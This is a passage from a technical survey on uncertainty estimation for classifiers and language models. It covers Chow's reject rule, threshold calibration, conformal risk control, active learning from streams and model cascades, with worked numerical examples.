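Bo Jiang also mixed models, adding Llama-3.1-8B to the Qwen3.5-27B team. The mixed team disagreed less often than the original one, but its vote count was better at detecting errors, with AUROC rising from 79.8% to 88.1% on TruthfulQA and from 64.7% to 67.5% on the yes-or-no questions. The amount of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for detecting errors. The two teams also gave different majority answers, so some of the change may come from differences in which questions they got wrong.

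### Questions with several good answers

Disagreement can also be high when every sampled answer is acceptable. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable answers. If a model gives each one half the time, the variation ratio is 0.5 and the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Uncertainty scores predicted errors well on questions with one good answer and much less well on ambiguous ones. When ambiguity was high, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was high or low. Ambiguous questions are common. More than half of the questions in AmbigQA, which extends Natural Questions, have several good answers, as do about 16% of those in TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as unambiguous.

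Sampled answers barely indicate whether a question is ambiguous. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from the rest with an AUROC of only 54%. The mutual information between successive answers also scored 54%, although it is designed to ignore ambiguity. The model's internal representations did better, at 71% to 73%, but reading them requires access to the model.

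Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two by the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. This improved error prediction across models and datasets. For some scores, the improvement was more than 10 points on a measure of how well rejecting uncertain answers removes errors. The method requires examples labelled for both ambiguity and errors.

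Comparing several models does not solve this problem, because each may give a different good answer. Hamidieh and colleagues found that their epistemic score worked best when the models' correct answers agreed and their wrong answers differed, as in translation. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, $X - W$ alone had an AUROC of 52.7%, close to chance.

### From small models to leading ones

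Most of these findings come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. The main exceptions are DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, both of which Wang and Zhang evaluated. The next table averages their AUROCs over the three open-ended question sets.

| Model | Semantic entropy, five answers | Average similarity, five answers | Stated probabilities, one response | Stated probabilities, five responses |
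|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.9% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9% | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.7% | 74.6% | 81.7% | 80.9% |

For GPT-5-mini, one response with stated probabilities scored ten points higher at detecting errors than semantic entropy from five answers, and adding four more responses did not help. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model varies its wording more, which makes it harder to tell whether its answers agree. The model answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so the CoQA part of its average is based on only roughly 25 errors.

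Hamidieh and colleagues tested two older commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Disagreement among a model's own answers had an AUROC of 59% for GPT-4o and 53%, barely better than chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing answers across models raised these to 70% and 58%. In a separate test on TriviaQA, they compared the answers of larger models, up to Qwen2.5-32B, with those of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both scores tended to get worse as the tested model grew, but the comparison with smaller models still helped.

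*Too Consistent to Detect* found that as models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed as common or increased. This suggests that sampling will miss a larger share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model makes 20 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones per hundred questions, and a larger model makes 5 and 10, the larger model is more accurate, but the share of errors that sampling cannot reveal rises from one third to two thirds. A detector that also used the internal state of a second model caught more self-consistent errors in three families of models. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in them.

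## When a fixed threshold is enough for one-pass decisions

When a system makes one-pass decisions by comparing an uncertainty score with a fixed threshold, the best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a referral.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that every error costs $L$, every referral costs $c$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If a prediction has a probability $e$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $eL$ on average and referring it costs $c$. Referral is cheaper when

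$$e > \frac{c}{L}$$

If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, the cut-off for review is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of error. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 inputs, with a 1% chance of error on 700, 10% on 200 and 40% on 100.

| Inputs referred | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 0 | 1,340 |
| The 100 at 40% | 27 | 100 | 640 |
| The 300 at 10% or 40% | 7 | 300 | 440 |
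| All | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A 5% cut-off sends the inputs at 10% and 40% to review, which gives the lowest total cost. Reviewing the 200 inputs at 10% is worthwhile even though the model is right on 180 of them, because the reviews cost 200 and prevent errors that would cost 400.

Operators often state a different goal, such as the highest coverage that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a target. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for this goal, for minimizing total cost, and for minimizing the error rate at a given coverage. The system accepts inputs whose probability of error is below a threshold, refers those above it, and may have to choose at random among those exactly at the threshold. However, the threshold depends on the goal. With a target of 5% in the example, the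 system would accept the 900 safer inputs and about half of the 100 at 40%. Each accepted prediction would cost 20 × 5%, or 1, on average, which is the same as the cost of a review, so the model would save nothing compared with reviewing everything. An operator who knows the costs should use them to set the cut-off for each input, which here lowers the error rate among accepted predictions to 1%.

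If the reviewer would be wrong with probability $h$, referral is worthwhile only when $e - h$ exceeds $c/L$. A reviewer who errs 2% of the time raises the cut-off in the example from 5% to 7%.

### Which measures estimate the probability of error

Either variation ratio equals the chance of error when the probabilities or vote shares behind it are calibrated, so a developer can then compare it directly with a 5% cut-off. Calibration matters most near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a 20% cut-off, Chow's rule accepts a prediction whether its top class has a probability of 88% or 96%, because the chance of error is below 20% in both cases.

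With two classes, a 5% chance of error corresponds to a predictive entropy of 0.286 bits. With ten classes, the same chance of error can give anything from 0.286 to 0.445 bits, depending on how that 5% is divided among the other nine classes. An entropy threshold of 0.445 bits would accept every input with at most a 5% chance of error, but also some with a chance of about 9%.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that the probability of error is at most half the entropy in bits. If the probabilities are calibrated, accepting only predictions with an entropy of at most 0.1 bits therefore keeps the chance of error within 5% for any number of classes. But this threshold also rejects some predictions that meet the 5% cut-off, such as a two-class prediction with a 2% chance of error, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits.

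Mutual information has no such bound, so the developer has to learn its cut-off from labelled data. The developer should do the same for entropy when there are more than two classes.

### Setting the threshold

The developer first runs the model on labelled validation data with as many passes as the system will use later, because unanimity is weaker evidence of certainty when there are fewer passes. The developer then groups the predictions by score and measures the error rate in each group. The table shows invented results for 2,000 inputs with ten votes each. The last three columns apply if the system accepts every input with at most the number of dissenting votes in that row.

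| Dissenting votes | Inputs | Errors | Error rate in group | Coverage | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | 75% | 2.0% | 1,100 |
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 85% | 2.7% | 1,220 |
| 2 | 120 | 18 | 15% | 91% | 3.5% | 1,460 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 96% | 4.6% | 1,860 |
| 4 or more | 80 | 31 | 39% | 100% | 6.0% | 2,400 |

With a 5% error cut-off, the system should accept only unanimous predictions, because a single dissenting vote means an 8% error rate. That estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a larger validation set would make the choice safer. The developer then checks the coverage. At 75% coverage, reviewers handle a quarter of all inputs. Finally, the developer needs to check the threshold on a second labelled set, because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set tends to do slightly worse on another.

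For a continuous score such as mutual information, the developer groups nearby values. If the error rate does not rise with the score, no threshold will work well. This happened with the ensemble of cell classifiers described earlier, where the most uncertain tenth of predictions contained fewer errors than average.

Ties limit the error rates that a vote count can reach. The table has only five, and a target of 4% falls between the rates at two thresholds. Accepting all inputs with fewer than three dissenting votes, plus a random 42% of those with exactly three, would give 4%. But random selection cannot bring the rate below 2%, because a random subset of the unanimous predictions is still wrong 2% of the time. Reaching 1% would require a way to distinguish among the unanimous inputs, such as their averaged probabilities.

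A single threshold may also be wrong for some classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model is overconfident only when it predicts "benign", a stricter threshold can be applied to those predictions without referring more of the other cases. Each class then needs enough labelled examples to set its own threshold.

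### Conformal risk control

An error rate measured on validation data may be low partly by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that adds a margin for this and gives a guarantee without assumptions about the model. The method works with any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. When a system either accepts or refers each prediction, the loss can be 1 if it accepts a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of inputs.

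Suppose that a threshold accepts $k$ errors among $n$ labelled calibration inputs. It passes if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, and the method chooses the most lenient threshold that passes. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next input as an accepted error, which is the worst case. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one that the developer would choose after seeing the next input's label too. With that other threshold, the average loss over all $n+1$ inputs is at most $\alpha$. If the next input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its own expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

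In the validation example, accepting only unanimous predictions gives 31/2,001, or 1.5%, and allowing one dissenting vote gives 2.3%. A 2% target therefore requires unanimity. The guarantee still holds with ties, but the system runs at about 1.5% when the target allows 2%. A small calibration set is a bigger obstacle. With fewer than 99 inputs, no threshold can meet a 1% target, even if the model makes no errors, so the system must refer every input.

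The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next input, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a particular calibration set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target. The error rate can also be much higher for one group of patients even when the average meets the target.

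The error rate among accepted predictions can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, so it does not meet the method's requirement. In the five-prediction example used earlier to explain risk-coverage curves, it rose from one in four with four predictions accepted to one in three with three accepted. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles this case by measuring how much the threshold's performance changes when one calibration input is removed, and subtracting that amount from the target error rate. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and the highest probability from one pass as the score, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy among accepted predictions from just below the 90% target to just above it. The proof assumes that no two inputs have the same score, so it does not cover plain vote counts. Adding a tiny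 random number to each score would break the ties.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this assumption, but scans from last year and this year may not if the hospital has bought a new scanner. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes the assumption as a limitation because practical data may violate it.

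Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the effect of a shift using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If all the calibration data come from one distribution, the expected loss can exceed its target by at most the distance between that distribution and the new one. With a target of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the expected loss could be as high as 12%. Reweighting the calibration data restores the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed and the developer knows how much more or less common each kind has become.

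### Choosing labels from a stream

Before each example in a stream is gone, a system learning from that stream must decide whether to request its label. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, tested such decisions on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their model estimated its probabilities from counts in labelled text. For each new example, they drew several versions of the model at random from the range the counts allowed, so the versions differed most where the counts were low.

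Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tried four ways of choosing which examples to label. The simplest was to draw two versions of the model and request a label whenever they disagreed. The second was to draw five, calculate the entropy of their votes and request a label when it exceeded a fixed threshold. The third was to request labels at random, with a higher chance for higher entropy. The fourth was to collect examples in batches and label the highest-scoring ones.

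A tagger that learned from all the text in order needed 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy on such words. With the selection rules, it needed only 18,000 to 25,000. The rules performed about equally well, so a fixed threshold lost little compared with ranking a batch. With larger batches, the program also had to examine far more unlabelled text to reach the same accuracy. But Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tuned the rules' settings by hand and reported the best, which a developer with a single live stream cannot do. The two-version rule has nothing to tune, and its requests become rarer as the model learns because two random versions disagree less often.

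They explain their preference for votes with an example about colored coins. If every version of the model gives a red coin a 55% or 60% chance of heads, they all predict heads. More flips of that coin would not change the prediction, even though the prediction will often be wrong. A rule that used the entropy of the averaged probabilities would keep selecting that coin for more flips.

Selecting documents one at a time by vote entropy can also be worse than training on all of them, as McCallum and Nigam found in a 1998 study of text classification. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, who cite the study, suspect that the collection contained many unusual documents that could cause disagreement but whose labels helped little in classifying the rest.

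In their survey of label selection in streams, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, describe several alternatives to a fixed threshold. One method requests labels for examples close to the boundary between two classes. It starts with a wide zone around the boundary and halves it until enough of the requested examples turn out to be misclassified. Another requests a label with probability

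$$P = \frac{b}{b + |m|}$$

where $m$ is the model's margin, a signed score that is zero at the boundary, and $b$ is a positive constant. With $b = 0.5$, the chance is 100% at the boundary, 50% at a margin of 0.5 and 10% at a margin of 4.5. A random rule like this still requests some labels where the model is confident, so it can reveal confident errors that a fixed threshold would never check.

### Warnings in simulated driving

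Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used all three measures to warn of dangerous steering in a driving simulator. Their network chose one of 200 steering angles for each camera image, with 128 dropout passes. A desktop computer kept up with the simulator's average of six images a second.

They marked 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe, depending on whether a straight line at the chosen angle, representing about three seconds of travel, stayed on the road. Mutual information separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 77%. To avoid missing dangerous situations, they chose a low threshold of 0.612, which flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

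At six images a second, a false-alarm rate of 28% would mean about 100 flagged images a minute during safe driving. If 1% of images were unsafe, only about one flag in 35 would be correct. The real rates may be worse, since Michelmore and colleagues chose the threshold on the same images they used to report its performance. Requiring several high scores in a row might remove many false alarms, but they did not test this.

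The threshold for the vote variation ratio was 0.75, so it triggered a warning only when fewer than a quarter of the passes agreed on any one angle. The threshold was probably this high because each class covered only a quarter of a degree. All three measures treat two neighbouring angles as no more alike than a sharp left and a sharp right, so many of the disagreements they count would hardly affect the car. A threshold chosen for 200 classes would not work for a network with 20.

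To predict crashes about three seconds ahead, Michelmore and colleagues lowered the mutual information threshold to 0.501, which detected 73% of crashes, again with 28% false alarms. In the first five crashes, mutual information first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 15 miles an hour, so the same warning time might not be enough at higher speeds.

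### Passing questions to a stronger model

A cascade answers easy questions with a small language model and passes the others to a larger one. In *Conformal Cascade*, Dou, Lian and Li (2026) sample 16 answers to each multiple-choice question and count the votes for each option. They use labelled questions to set a minimum vote share, then accept the small model's answer if exactly one option reaches it and otherwise pass the question on.

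Suppose the votes are 10 for A, 4 for B and 1 each for C and D. If the minimum share is 50%, only A qualifies and the system accepts it. If the minimum is 20%, B also qualifies, so the system sends the question to the larger model. When the minimum is above 50%, at most one option can reach it, so the method is a fixed threshold on the vote variation ratio.

The developer uses labelled questions to set the minimum share low enough that the correct answer reaches it on at least a chosen fraction of questions, such as 95%. If the questions are exchangeable, the small model then gives an accepted wrong answer on at most 5% of them. Accepted errors from the larger model can add up to another 5%, so a developer who wants a total of at most 5% must allow 2.5% for each model. The guarantee does not cover questions on which neither model produces a single qualifying option.

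If the small model never produces the correct answer on 6% of the labelled questions, no positive minimum share can meet the 95% requirement, so every option qualifies and the system passes on every question. Repeated errors therefore reduce the savings without breaking the guarantee, as long as they are as common in the labelled questions as in later ones.

Dou and colleagues tested four families of open models on 18 benchmarks. Their method beat the best cascade with a tuned confidence threshold on most combinations of family and benchmark. On easier benchmarks, the small model handled the vast majority of questions with no loss of accuracy.

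If the small model costs $c_1$ per question, the larger one costs $c_2$, and the system passes a share $r$ of the questions to the larger model, the average cost per question is $c_1 + r c_2$. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the costs are 1 and 2.7 and the system passes on 20% of questions, so the average is 1.54, or 43% less than using the larger model every time. The cascade is cheaper only if the small model keeps more than $c_1/c_2$ of the questions, which is 37% here.

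This comparison assumes that the larger model would also produce 16 answers. A single answer from it would cost about 0.17, much less than 16 answers from the small model. Repeated sampling is therefore an expensive way to decide whether to ask a larger model once, unless the price gap between the models is much wider.

Checking agreement between different models takes fewer answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), two inexpensive models answer each reasoning problem, and the system accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, a panel of four models decides. This was as accurate as using all four models every time, and its average cost was close to that of using two. Repeated sampling from one model at the same average cost was much less accurate on the harder benchmarks. Adding a third model to the first stage did not improve the results further.

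A threshold on the small model's confidence doesn't account for whether the larger model would do any better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule refers an input when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than a fixed margin that reflects the added burden of referral. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points. On one question, the small model has a 60% chance of being right and the larger one 95%. On another, the chances are 40% and 45%. Only the first question is worth referring, but if the small model's confidence matches its chance of being right, any threshold that refers the first would also refer the second.

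The simple threshold is optimal if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds when the second model is equally reliable on every input. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, the threshold can fail when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are noisy, or when the data shift. In all three cases, they found that a small extra model trained to predict how much referring an input to the second model would help could do much better.

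The earlier experiments give little reason to rely on mutual information to tell whether an individual input is ambiguous or the model has learned too little about inputs like it. In theory, it should make this distinction and so help with ambiguous inputs, which a second model may also be unable to resolve.

### When one threshold is enough

The conditions for a single threshold follow from the expected saving from referring an input:

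$$g = L(e-h) - c$$

Here $e$ is the model's chance of error on that input and $h$ is the reviewer's. If the costs of separate inputs add up, each input can be decided independently, and referring those with positive $g$ gives the lowest total cost. A fixed threshold is enough if the score is above it when $g$ is positive and below it when $g$ is negative. The score does not have to be a probability or correctly rank inputs on the same side of the threshold. If $L$, $h$ and $c$ are the same for every input, the score only has to separate high error probabilities from low ones at a value that stays the same.

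Unequal error costs violate these conditions even when the probabilities are perfect. Suppose that missing a tumour costs 100, a false alarm costs 5 and a review costs 1. Predicting "no tumour" has a lower expected cost than a review only if the probability of a tumour is below 1%, and predicting "tumour" does only if it is above 80%. Scans with tumour probabilities of 3% and 97% have the same averaged variation ratio and predictive entropy, but the system should refer the first for review and accept the second. Two thresholds on the probability itself solve this problem. When the costs are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of referrals and sets thresholds from the ROC curve, which plots detections against false alarms.

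When reviews are limited, the decisions depend on each other, because each referral leaves one fewer review for later inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive each day and reviewers can handle 50. A threshold that refers 5% of inputs on average will exceed the limit on nearly half of all days. One that refers 38 inputs on average would rarely exceed it, but would leave about 12 reviews unused on a typical day. A better threshold changes during the day. It is high when few reviews remain and many inputs are still to come, and falls to Chow's cut-off once there are enough reviews for all the remaining inputs. If inputs can wait an hour, reviewers can instead choose the most uncertain inputs from each hour.

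The error rate at a given score changes when the data shift, as the experiments on corrupted images showed, so the threshold needs regular checks against new labels. Reviewing a random sample of accepted predictions is more reliable than monitoring coverage. With 200 such reviews a month, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% would increase the expected number of errors found from 4 to 12.

Reviewing randomly chosen cases also shows how often the sampled predictions all agree on a wrong answer. No threshold on disagreement can catch these errors. If the error rate among unanimous predictions is above Chow's cut-off, the system must refer all of them or use another signal, such as the output of a different model.

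The value of labeling one example can depend on which others are labeled, so labeling near-copies in a batch can waste effort. A stream avoids some of this waste if the model learns from each label before the next example arrives, because near-copies of the labeled example then score lower. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that delayed labels can lead to repeated requests for similar examples. If thirty nearly identical photographs score above a fixed threshold before the first label comes back, the system will request labels for all thirty. To avoid this, it would have to compare each new example with those still awaiting labels.
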